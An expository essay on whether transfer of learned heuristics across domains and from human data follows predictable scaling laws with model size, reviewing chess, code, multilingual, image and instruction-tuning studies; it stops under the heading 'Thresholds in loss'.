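# Transfer of heuristics from humans to machines and across domains: does it scale predictably with model size?

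## What heuristics, transfer and predictable scaling mean

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often gives a good answer with little effort. Machine-learning systems learn many heuristics from people, through the text people write, the judgements they record and the tasks they perform on camera. Systems sometimes apply what they learned in one domain to another, and researchers call the effect of that earlier learning transfer. Researchers also use scaling laws to plan large models. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computation. Researchers still disagree about whether transfer follows such formulas, partly because they use the same words for different claims.

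### Two rules of thumb

In the standard human example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people judge whether a random word of three or more letters from an English text is more likely to start with r or to have r as its third letter. They answer by calling words to mind, and "road" comes more easily than "car" because memory is easier to search by first letter. Most people therefore wrongly judge that words starting with r are more common. Tversky and Kahneman used the name availability for the rule of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is a decent rule because people usually recall members of a large class faster than members of a small one, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

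Chess provides the machine example. Players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, and add up both sides before agreeing to an exchange. Chess programs have long used a similar sum in their evaluation function, the formula that scores a position without playing it out. The sum is sometimes misleading. For example, a rook and a pawn total six points, as do a knight and a bishop, but the knight and bishop are usually stronger in the middle of a game.

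### How heuristics reached machines

The oldest way to transfer heuristics from humans to machines is to write them in by hand. Programmers of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s interviewed specialists, such as physicians, and encoded their answers as if-then rules. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, also started from hand-written heuristics, but it could modify them and generate new ones.

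Two decades earlier, Arthur Samuel had combined hand-written and learned heuristics in a program that played checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he gave the program the rules and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but didn't tell it how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad to have. The program worked out the weights by playing. According to *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, the features included piece advantage, mobility and control of the centre, and the weights moved up or down depending on whether the program won. After eight to ten hours of machine play, it played better than Samuel. The course notes put its play at championship level, which overstates its strength, since Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that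 it still could not outplay masters.

The essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton argues from the field's history that building in researchers' own understanding always helps at first, but progress then levels off, the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way, and the breakthrough comes from people who use far more computation for search and learning. Deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed edge detection. Sutton attributes all four cases to the falling price of computation, because knowledge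 that helps when computation is limited stops mattering when much more is available.

Four fields are a small sample, and the man making the argument chose them. He also grants that vision networks still rely on convolution and certain invariances, which are human design choices. More important here, he argues against programming human knowledge into systems, and the factor he considers is computation. He says little about knowledge that a network learns from human records, and nothing about the number of parameters. Still, he ends by wishing for agents that can discover as people do, instead of containing what people have discovered, and that wish is in some tension with training systems on the written record.

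Learning from human records makes interviews with experts unnecessary. Samuel's sequel already described a "book learning" procedure. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues noted in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) that CrazyAra, a program for the chess variant Crazyhouse, began by training on existing human games. Language models take the method furthest by training on an enormous body of human writing that mixes good rules of thumb with bad ones.

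AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned from the rules and by playing itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had still formed human chess concepts. They fed the network positions from human games, recorded its internal activations, and fitted linear models to predict human concepts from those activations, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, or the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, would give the position. After 64,000 training steps, the fit for the Stockfish score exceeded an r² of 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards (1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average). Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation depended mainly on material, the count of pieces, and king safety and mobility became important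 only late in training.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a good fit shows only correlation, so the network may hold something that merely accompanies the human concept. The overlap is also incomplete. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and the program puts less weight on material than people do. But even a partial overlap means that a system can hold a human-looking heuristic that no human gave it, so finding one does not prove that it was transferred from people.

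### Transfer needs a comparison

Transfer is the change in performance on a target task caused by earlier training on a different source. Measuring it requires a second model of the same size without that earlier training. If the model with earlier training solves 60% of the target problems and the second model solves 45%, transfer is 15 percentage points. If the second model solves 70% instead, transfer is minus 10 points, which is called negative transfer.

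The earlier training is usually pre-training, a broad first round. Fine-tuning follows, a smaller round on data from the target task. In either round, the model may learn by imitation, which means reproducing the next word a person wrote or the next movement in a demonstration (a record of a person, or another expert, doing the task). It may instead learn by reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward.

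Chess variants can illustrate transfer between neighbouring domains. Tomašev and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero for each of nine altered rule sets and estimated the value of the pieces under each. For each variant, they used 10,000 fast self-play games to fit a formula that predicts a game's result from only the difference in piece counts. They then divided the fitted weights by the pawn's weight to put the values on the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 (rounded to one decimal place).

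| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook values, ordinary chess | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ordinary chess, estimated from self-play | 1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Castling forbidden | 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Pawns may also step sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

A player who uses the textbook piece values in chess without castling will hardly go wrong. If pawns can move sideways, the same player would refuse to give up a rook for three pawns, thinking it a loss of two points, when on these estimates the trade is even. To tell whether the textbook values do net harm there, we would have to compare this player with one who starts with no piece values. Tomašev and colleagues caution against treating the estimates as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games are less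 varied than human play and tend to last longer. Still, the same rule of thumb survives one change of domain and misleads after another, and the player's size is not a factor in this comparison.

### Loss, task score and the power law

Researchers measure performance mainly by loss and task scores. Loss is a continuous measure of prediction error, so lower is better. A language model's loss is higher when it gave less probability to the word that came next. A task score measures success as a user would, for example by the share of problems solved. The two may not improve together, because a model can get slightly better at predicting every word for a long time before it solves one more problem.

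Most scaling laws concern loss, and most have the form of a power law: multiply the size by some fixed factor, and the loss always changes by another fixed factor. An invented example, with N for the number of parameters:

L(N) = 4 × (N / 10 million)^(−0.1)

Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.794. The loss is 4.00 at 10 million parameters, 3.18 at 100 million, 2.52 at 1 billion and 2.00 at 10 billion. A model a thousand times larger has half the loss, and each tenfold step brings a smaller improvement than the last (about 0.82, 0.65 and 0.52). The points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Someone who had trained only the two smallest models could extend that line to predict the largest model's loss of 2.00.

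Real curves are straight only in the middle. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, described the usual shape across dozens of papers: the loss begins at the level of random guessing, enters a stretch where a power law fits, and flattens out at a floor that more scale does not lower. Within the middle stretch a common formula has one term for model size and one for the amount of data D:

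L(N, D) = A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

Researchers fit the constants to results from a particular setup, and the constants hold for that setup. Villalobos notes that an influential set of 2020 laws for language models turned out to be suboptimal when other researchers chose better training settings and tested at larger scales.

### Model size is one of several things that grow

As the two terms in that formula show, "scale" covers several quantities. Model size is the number of trainable parameters. Data quantity is how much material the model trains on, and data variety is how many different sources and situations that material covers. A million robot demonstrations from a thousand kitchens have more variety than a million from one kitchen, though the quantity is the same. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the usual language-model design, it is roughly proportional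 to parameters times words, so training ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computation.

Developers tend to increase parameter count along with the amount and variety of training text, so the largest model in a product family often differs from the smallest in all three. If transfer rises with parameter count across such a family, we can't tell from that trend alone which of the three caused it.

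Experiments can separate the effect of model size from that of data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) held the amount of Python code fixed and varied the number of parameters. Models trained from scratch on a small amount of code stopped improving as they grew, because they had run out of data. Models first trained on the same English text kept improving, though less steeply than with plentiful code. At any given size, the gap between the two is transfer. Hernandez and colleagues express it as "effective data transferred", the extra code the from-scratch model would have needed to catch up.

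McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, followed an AlphaZero network of constant size through training, and many human concepts began to appear in it at around 32,000 steps. More self-play and computation produced those heuristics, rather than a larger network.

### Three readings of the question

"Does transfer scale predictably with model size?" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Transfer gets larger as models grow.
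- (b) Transfer grows along a curve that someone could fit to small models and extend to large ones.
- (c) The transfer of larger models is easier to forecast than that of smaller ones. If a forecaster always works from models up to a tenth of the target's size, the forecasts miss by less as the target gets bigger.

Reading (b) implies (a), since a rising curve means that transfer grows. But (a) does not imply (b), and (b) does not imply (c). The numbers below give transfer in points of task score for two tasks. Both the tasks and the numbers are invented.

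| Parameters | Task P: transfer | Task Q: average transfer | Task Q: typical spread between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 4 | ±1 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 8 | ±2 |
| 10 billion | 4 | 16 | ±4 |
| 100 billion | 19 | 32 | ±8 |

On task P, transfer rises at every step, so (a) is true. A forecaster who had results from the first three models would have predicted 5 points for the fourth, and the actual figure was 19, so (b) is false. Fitting a curve to all four points afterwards doesn't make (b) true, because (b) requires that someone would have drawn that curve before seeing the fourth result.

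On task Q, average transfer doubles with every tenfold increase in model size. Extrapolating from the first three averages gives the correct fourth, so reading (b) is true. But at every size, individual training runs scatter around the average by a quarter of its value. The error in a forecast for a single model is therefore the same percentage at 100 billion parameters as at 100 million, and eight times larger in points, so reading (c) is false.

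Reading (c) can hold even if transfer does not grow with model size. If transfer went 9, 1, 6, 5, 5, 5 from the smallest model to the largest, the larger models would be easier to forecast although their transfer had not grown. Each reading also needs a stated measure, because the same models can satisfy (b) when measured by loss and fail it when measured by task score.

Researchers answer the question in three broad ways. The smooth-law view is that transfer grows with model size according to a formula that holds well beyond the models used to fit it. Hernandez and colleagues concluded this from their work on English and Python. The threshold view is that transfer is absent below some scale and present above it, which researchers often call emergence, so (a) may be true of a task while (b) fails. The third view is that there is no general law, and whether transfer grows at all depends on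 the task, the training data and the base model. Villalobos came close to this position when he found no simple universal scaling law for transfer between arbitrary tasks.

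## The case that transfer follows a smooth law

The best-known evidence for a smooth law comes from an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues on English and Python. They trained one group of models only on Python. They pre-trained a second group on English (24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books) and a third on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, mostly C, C++, Java and JavaScript, then fine-tuned both on Python. They varied the number of parameters and the amount of Python, each over about four orders of magnitude, and measured the loss on held-out Python files.

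### Transfer counted in characters

Effective data transferred, or D_T, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pre-trained model of the same size. D_T is measured in characters, so someone deciding whether to pay for more code can compare it directly with the amount they would buy.

Hernandez and colleagues found that a short formula described D_T well:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

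Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants depend on the pre-training:

| Pre-training | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a 40-million-parameter model trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python, (D_F)^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives roughly 140 million characters, or about 470 times the Python the model got. The team read a figure of about 1,000 times off their plot for the same case. The formula is a compromise across many model sizes and datasets, so an error of a factor of two at one point is not alarming, but anyone who uses it to budget data should allow for errors of that size.

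Pre-training on a mix that includes code gives the same model the equivalent of about 550 million characters of Python, nearly four times as much as pre-training on English alone. The advantage is about elevenfold when there is only a single character of Python to train on, and it shrinks as the amount of Python grows. The team had expected more than a tenfold gain when a model sees only a few examples, and concluded that other programming languages are a poor substitute for Python.

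The English text may have contained some Python, in which case part of the measured transfer would be ordinary training on Python. Large models pre-trained on English performed as if they had seen an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text, so the team added that much Python to it. If hidden Python had explained the original result, the addition should have doubled the effective data. It instead multiplied the effective data by 4.5, so most of the original effect came from English.

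### Ten times the parameters or a hundred times the data

The exponents determine how much extra fine-tuning data has the same effect on D_T as a larger model. Ten times the parameters multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, and a hundred times the Python data multiplies it by 100^0.18, or about 2.3. Because β is roughly twice α, the data has to grow by roughly the square of the increase in parameters to have the same effect.

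This rule holds only for pre-training on English. With the exponents for text and code, matching a tenfold increase in parameters would take about 9,000 times as much Python. The difference comes from a smaller α, which means that extra Python adds less to the transfer when a model already knows other programming languages. Code doesn't make parameters more valuable, since β is 0.38 in both rows.

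Hernandez and colleagues suggest that α measures how close the source is to the target, and that β depends only on the model's architecture and the target. They base the suggestion about β on two pre-training mixtures and one target. β stayed the same when the source changed, but they did not test what happens when the target changes.

The formula also doesn't predict loss, which a forecaster would want. D_T is an amount of data, and converting it into a loss requires a curve for models trained from scratch. The team tried to fit one formula to all their from-scratch runs, but the fit was too poor to build on. They think more careful tuning would have fixed this.

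### Where pre-training hurts

The formula applies when fine-tuning data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to come within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python, and counted up to a tenth of that amount as scarce. Above that, the formula fits less well, and pre-training eventually hurts the smallest models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained. The pre-trained models never caught up, even with ten or a hundred times the Python they should have needed.

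The team called this ossification, meaning that pre-training sets the weights in a way that is hard for later training to undo. This negative transfer affected small models with ample data. Better tuning might have prevented it, but the team didn't investigate that. They also say large models could behave quite differently in the same situation.

They also cautioned that they had tested only one target language, one architecture (the transformer, the standard design for language models) and one kind of training, next-word prediction. Their settings came from earlier work on training from scratch on English. They didn't know whether the power law would appear for other pairs of datasets or under reinforcement learning.

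*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) gives a later reason to take those caveats seriously. It fitted the same kind of formula to models of heart recordings. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model saved data on all six target tasks, but the exponent on model size was negative every time, so by Hernandez and colleagues' measure, D_T, larger models saved relatively less. Larger pre-trained models did not necessarily perform worse, because D_T compares each model with one of the same size trained from scratch. If large from-scratch models also learn well from few examples, pre-training has less data to save. Theorists are working on when such savings should appear at all. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026), for example, tries to explain why models need less target data after more pre-training.

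### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues kept the pre-training data fixed, so they couldn't tell how much more of it would help. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, varied it. They pre-trained image networks on computer-generated scenes, which are cheap because the software that draws a scene already knows what is in it, and then fine-tuned them on small sets of real photographs. For n synthetic images, the error on real photographs followed

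error ≈ D × n^(−a) + C

The first term shrinks as the number of synthetic images grows, but C, the transfer gap, stays the same. If a user needs 90% accuracy and the gap is 0.15, no number of synthetic images will be enough, because the error can't fall below 15%. The user would do better to change how the software draws the scenes.

Mikami and colleagues compared five versions of ResNet, a common image network, with 18 to 152 layers, on two pairs of tasks. The gap fell along a rough power law as the networks grew, which they took to agree with Hernandez and colleagues. The result is helpful because it measures the error rate on the task itself, while many smooth laws describe only loss. But the study compared only five networks, and the largest has only about five times the parameters of the smallest. The fits were also unstable enough that the team fixed D at one value for every setting.

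In a side experiment, Mikami and colleagues varied the synthetic scenes. Using more objects, random lighting and random backgrounds generally narrowed the gap, but adding surface textures to the objects widened it. They suspect that the networks had learned to recognise the synthetic objects by texture, a shortcut that works less well in photographs than in the generated images. Without textures, the networks had to use shape, which transfers better. A harmful heuristic can therefore go unnoticed in a curve for overall error, and this one was revealed only by changing the data.

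Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, carried the transfer gap over to language. He took 15 snapshots of a single 2.8-billion-parameter model at different stages of its pre-training, fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets, and fitted

L(p, f) = (A × p^(−a) + G) × f^(−b) + E

where p is the amount of pre-training, f the number of fine-tuning data points, G the transfer gap and E the loss that no model could remove. The gap sits inside the brackets, so fine-tuning wears it down, at a speed that depends on b. The third column below, calculated from Barnett's fitted values, gives what the gap still adds to the loss after unlimited pre-training and 1,000 data points.

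| Target data | Transfer gap G | Loss left by the gap at f = 1,000 | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.11 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.76 |

The gaps differ by a factor of about fifteen, and they evidently depend on more than how unfamiliar the material is. A cat's genome has a smaller gap than a statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss: it contains little structure for a model to learn, so little is missing after pre-training. The emails have a larger gap than mathematics papers published after pre-training, even though the pre-training data already included Enron emails.

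Barnett doesn't derive a law for how transfer changes with model size. He first tried to include model size but gave up because he lacked the resources for enough training runs. He speculates that larger models have smaller gaps, which would fit the ResNet result, but his data can't confirm this.

### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, skipped fine-tuning and asked whether a model's loss on one kind of data predicts its loss on another. They trained 528 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets, some of them all code and others with almost none. The losses were related by a shifted power law:

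target loss − floor ≈ K × (source loss − source floor)^κ

Each floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If κ is 1, successive equal cuts in the source loss each lower the target loss by the same amount. If κ is above 1, each cut lowers the target loss by less than the one before, and if κ is below 1, by more.

Part of this work measures transfer in the strict sense. When a model trained on English predicts code, the natural comparison is an untrained model, which guesses about equally badly at any size, so any fall in the loss on code comes from training on English. That loss fell smoothly, but with diminishing returns. Its floor was also well above the loss that training on code achieves, which is much the same finding as a transfer gap. On multiple-choice tests, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, returns mostly increased.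 They suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training data that only larger or longer-trained models fit.

They also tested their forecasts by training six larger models with about 20 times the computation of any model in the fit, and most of the curves extended to them well. In a more demanding test, they assumed a developer had trained a large model on one dataset and only eight small ones on another, and predicted the large model's loss for the second dataset. The error was 1.2% on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, but at least 10% on a set of school science questions, whichever method they used.

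Those predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit to models already trained. But the new models had 3.3 billion parameters, only about twice the 1.7 billion of the largest model in the fit, so most of the twentyfold increase came from more data and the choice of a better-balanced run.

### Transfer between human languages

The widest test of a transfer law comes from multilingual models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their law starts from the usual formula with one term for parameters and one for data, and replaces the data term with an effective amount:

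effective data = target-language data + τ₁ × data in language 1 + τ₂ × data in language 2 + … + τ_other × all remaining data

Each τ converts an amount of data in one language into an equivalent amount in the target language. If τ from Spanish to Portuguese were 0.2, a billion tokens of Spanish (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads) would count as 200 million tokens of Portuguese. Hernandez and colleagues also express transfer as an amount of target data, but the ATLAS formula then gives a loss.

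Longpre and colleagues fitted the law to smaller models and used it to predict results for the largest ones, with an r² of 0.89. The standard formula, which uses only the target language's data, had an r² of −0.99, which is worse than guessing the average. Almost all of the improvement came from including the other languages' data as a single total. Giving particular languages separate rates did not improve predictions for larger models, but it raised the r² for unseen mixtures of languages from 0.66 to 0.82.

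The team built a 38-by-38 table scoring how much training on one language helps or hurts learning another. They first trained a model on one language for 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on an even mix of that language and a second one, and counted the tokens it took to reach the same loss in the first language. If it took 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, the second language neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scored 0. A pair that took 63 billion tokens scored 0.5, and one that took 105 billion scored −0.5. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training results.

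English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, and related languages such as Spanish and Catalan helped each other. But languages usually interfered with each other, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. All the models used for the table had 2 billion parameters, so it shows the pattern of transfer at one size but not how each entry changes with size.

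Model size comes in with their law for adding languages. For K languages, with D_t tokens in each,

L = L_∞ + A × K^φ / N^a + B × K^ψ / D_t^b

The estimated values are 0.11 for φ and −0.04 for ψ. The positive φ means that adding languages uses up model capacity, and the negative ψ means that each language then needs slightly less data because training on the others helps. To serve four times as many languages without increasing the loss in any of them, a developer needs about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. The penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, and adding parameters reduced it more than adding data did.

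They also found a counterpart to ossification. Fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language beat training from scratch at first, but with 2-billion-parameter models, training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The computation needed to reach the crossover grew as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the crossover in tokens grows as N^0.65, so fine-tuning stays ahead for about 4.5 times as many tokens when the model is ten times larger. Hernandez and colleagues had wondered whether large models would ossify differently, and on this fitted curve they ossify later. The curve comes from one multilingual mixture and ignores repeated data, and the team has no explanation for the differences between languages.

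Estimates of directed transfer can already help plan training data. In *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026), a mix of scans chosen with a transfer law reached a mean loss of 0.045 at a medium data budget, compared with 0.080 for a mix chosen with the same curves but with transfer between scan types left out. The paper leaves open whether this advantage holds in larger models.

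### Saturation in image recognition

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) is often cited against this view. It covers more than 4,800 experiments with image models of ten million to ten billion parameters, most of which other researchers had trained for other purposes. Each model was trained to label a huge collection of images, then tested on more than 20 new recognition tasks, usually with only a few labelled examples per category. As accuracy on the original task rose, accuracy on most of the new tasks levelled off, often far below 100%. On some tasks, such as classifying tissue from bowel cancer or land use in aerial photographs, it had stopped improving within the range of existing models.

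Their formula for this is another power law with a floor:

target error = k × (source error)^a + e_IR

The floor e_IR is the error that would remain if the source task were solved perfectly. It depends on more than the difficulty of the target task, because it shifted when Abnar and colleagues changed the source data or the number of examples. They traced it to the network's features. A classifier for the tissue images did better with features from layer 5 or 6 than with those from the top, so what the upper layers had learned about everyday photographs did not help.

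They fitted the curve to the weaker models and predicted the stronger ones with very small errors. So levelling off is not evidence against a smooth law, and their own results follow one. When they varied model size, data and training time separately, the points for each target fell on a single curve. Once they knew a model's source accuracy, also knowing its size barely helped them predict its target accuracy.

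In the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, D_T grows without limit as models grow. But if target performance stops at a floor that a from-scratch model could pass with enough target data, as the formula of Abnar and colleagues implies, D_T must eventually stop growing. The two formulas therefore can't both hold for the same pair of tasks at every size. Both can fit the existing data because Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on code with language models, while Abnar and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on photographs with image models and left language for future work. Later studies favour a floor, since Mikami, Barnett and Brandfonbrener and their colleagues all needed one. However, Mikami and colleagues found that a larger network lowers the floor, whereas in the formula of Abnar and colleagues no increase in size brings error below e_IR.

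Abnar and colleagues also explicitly dispute Hernandez and colleagues' expectation that training settings matter little compared with parameters and data. When they strengthened the penalty on large weights in the network's final layer, performance fell on the source task but rose on several target tasks, and the best setting varied by target. If a developer changes such settings between a small model and a large one, the large model's transfer can depart from the curve without the developer noticing.

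### Forecasts within a range

Reading (b), that a curve fitted to small models can be extended to large ones, has good support when the measure is loss and the source, target and training recipe stay the same. The support comes mainly from later work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues, who predicted the loss of larger models that they had kept out of the fit. Hernandez and colleagues fitted their formula to models they had already trained, and they call their one extrapolation, to a model the size of GPT-3, relatively speculative. The support is weaker for task scores, because they can follow loss poorly, and it comes from image recognition.

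The constants differ from case to case, so a developer has to measure the gap, the exchange rates and even the sign of the exponent on model size for each pair of source and target. Reading (a), that transfer grows with model size, held for Python, the synthetic images and the penalty on added languages, but it failed for heart recordings, which weakens it as a general claim.

None of these teams tested reading (c), that larger models are easier to forecast. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that many of their fits were noisier at high losses, where the smallest and least-trained models lie. They could not tell whether this was only noise or whether the power law fails there.

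## The case that transfer appears only above a threshold

The smooth curves in the previous section mostly describe loss. When researchers count solved tasks instead, they sometimes find that transfer is absent or harmful in small models and helpful in large ones. One example is instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it will follow instructions for new tasks. In 2021 a team at Google reported that this helped their larger models but made the smaller ones worse.

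### Instruction tuning in 2021

A model trained only to continue text continues a request instead of carrying it out. When Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, asked such a model to translate "The dog runs" into French, it carried on in English about the dog running after a cat. To change this, they grouped 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task roughly as a request to a person. They then fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on all the clusters except one to produce FLAN, and tested it on the cluster they had left out.

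The table compares FLAN with the same model before instruction tuning on tasks from held-out clusters, without worked examples in the prompt. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Held-out task | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary science questions (OpenbookQA) | 41.8 | 77.4 |
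| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 42.0 | 61.7 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 57.0 | 56.4 |

The gains are large where the task needs an instruction and disappear where it amounts to continuing a text, as in HellaSwag. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned model handled instructions so badly that the team gave it prompts written for GPT-3 instead. But including instructions in the training data clearly mattered. Fine-tuning on the same tasks with only inputs and outputs gave an average of 37.3 over four held-out clusters, compared with 55.2 with instructions.

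The team then repeated the experiment at five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They trained on about 40 tasks and tested on three held-out clusters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models and lowered the scores of the other three, an example of negative transfer. They suggested that learning 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room to learn how to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation. They had no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so instruction tuning could start to help anywhere in that range.

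### Later work with smaller models

Other teams soon got instruction tuning to work below that range. Wei, Bosma and colleagues cite a 140-million-parameter model that improved on unseen tasks when its prompts included a few examples, and an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that improved without any. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, whereas FLAN has only a decoder, so network design may explain part of the difference. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that a third team combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

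*The Flan Collection* (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. Only the smallest model stopped improving on held-out tasks before reaching the full 1,873. On tasks included in training, scores peaked at about 200 tasks and then declined, but larger models peaked later and declined less. This fits the idea that tasks compete for a model's capacity, though small models evidently still benefited. Small models still do worse in absolute terms. In *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023), the three instruction-tuned T5 models with fewer than a billion parameters performed poorly.

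The threshold in the FLAN experiment was therefore a property of one model family and one training recipe.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay near chance until models reach some scale, then rise well above chance. They also count a technique as emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until models reach some scale, and they include instruction tuning as an example.

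Most of their cases involve transfer, since pre-training lifts a model above chance on tasks it never trained on. On three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 did so at 175 billion, Gopher at 280 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher but more data. The lowest figure on the list is 40 million parameters, for a technique that helps models add eight-digit numbers by writing out the intermediate steps.

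Parameter count alone doesn't set the threshold. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason, and they say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

They also infer from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This follows only if smaller models show no other signs of progress, and the main objection to emergence is that they often show some.

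### How a harsh metric produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any wrong step ruins the answer, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power.

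| Success on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Each model is slightly better than the last at single steps, but the task score rises from near zero to nearly perfect. At 0.50 per step the task score is 0.001 and at 0.60 it is 0.006, so a test with a hundred problems would most likely record zero for both, and the weaker models would appear to have no ability. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the rise looks more abrupt when researchers have tested only a few models, which is common because large models are expensive. Scoring each step separately, or measuring the loss on the correct answer, shows the steady progress.

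Wei, Tay and colleagues had foreseen part of this. They measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they also observed jumps on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that a single error could make wrong. And the loss did not predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

The objection also fits FLAN poorly. Raising a success rate to the tenth power can make a gain look tiny but can't turn it into a loss, and the smaller FLAN models got worse. Later success with other models and recipes undermined the FLAN threshold.

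Another objection is that many supposedly separate abilities are one ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a study by Lu and colleagues, who attributed emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, a long list of emergent tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because one underlying change could explain many of them. This would not settle whether the underlying ability grows smoothly.

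### Thresholds in loss

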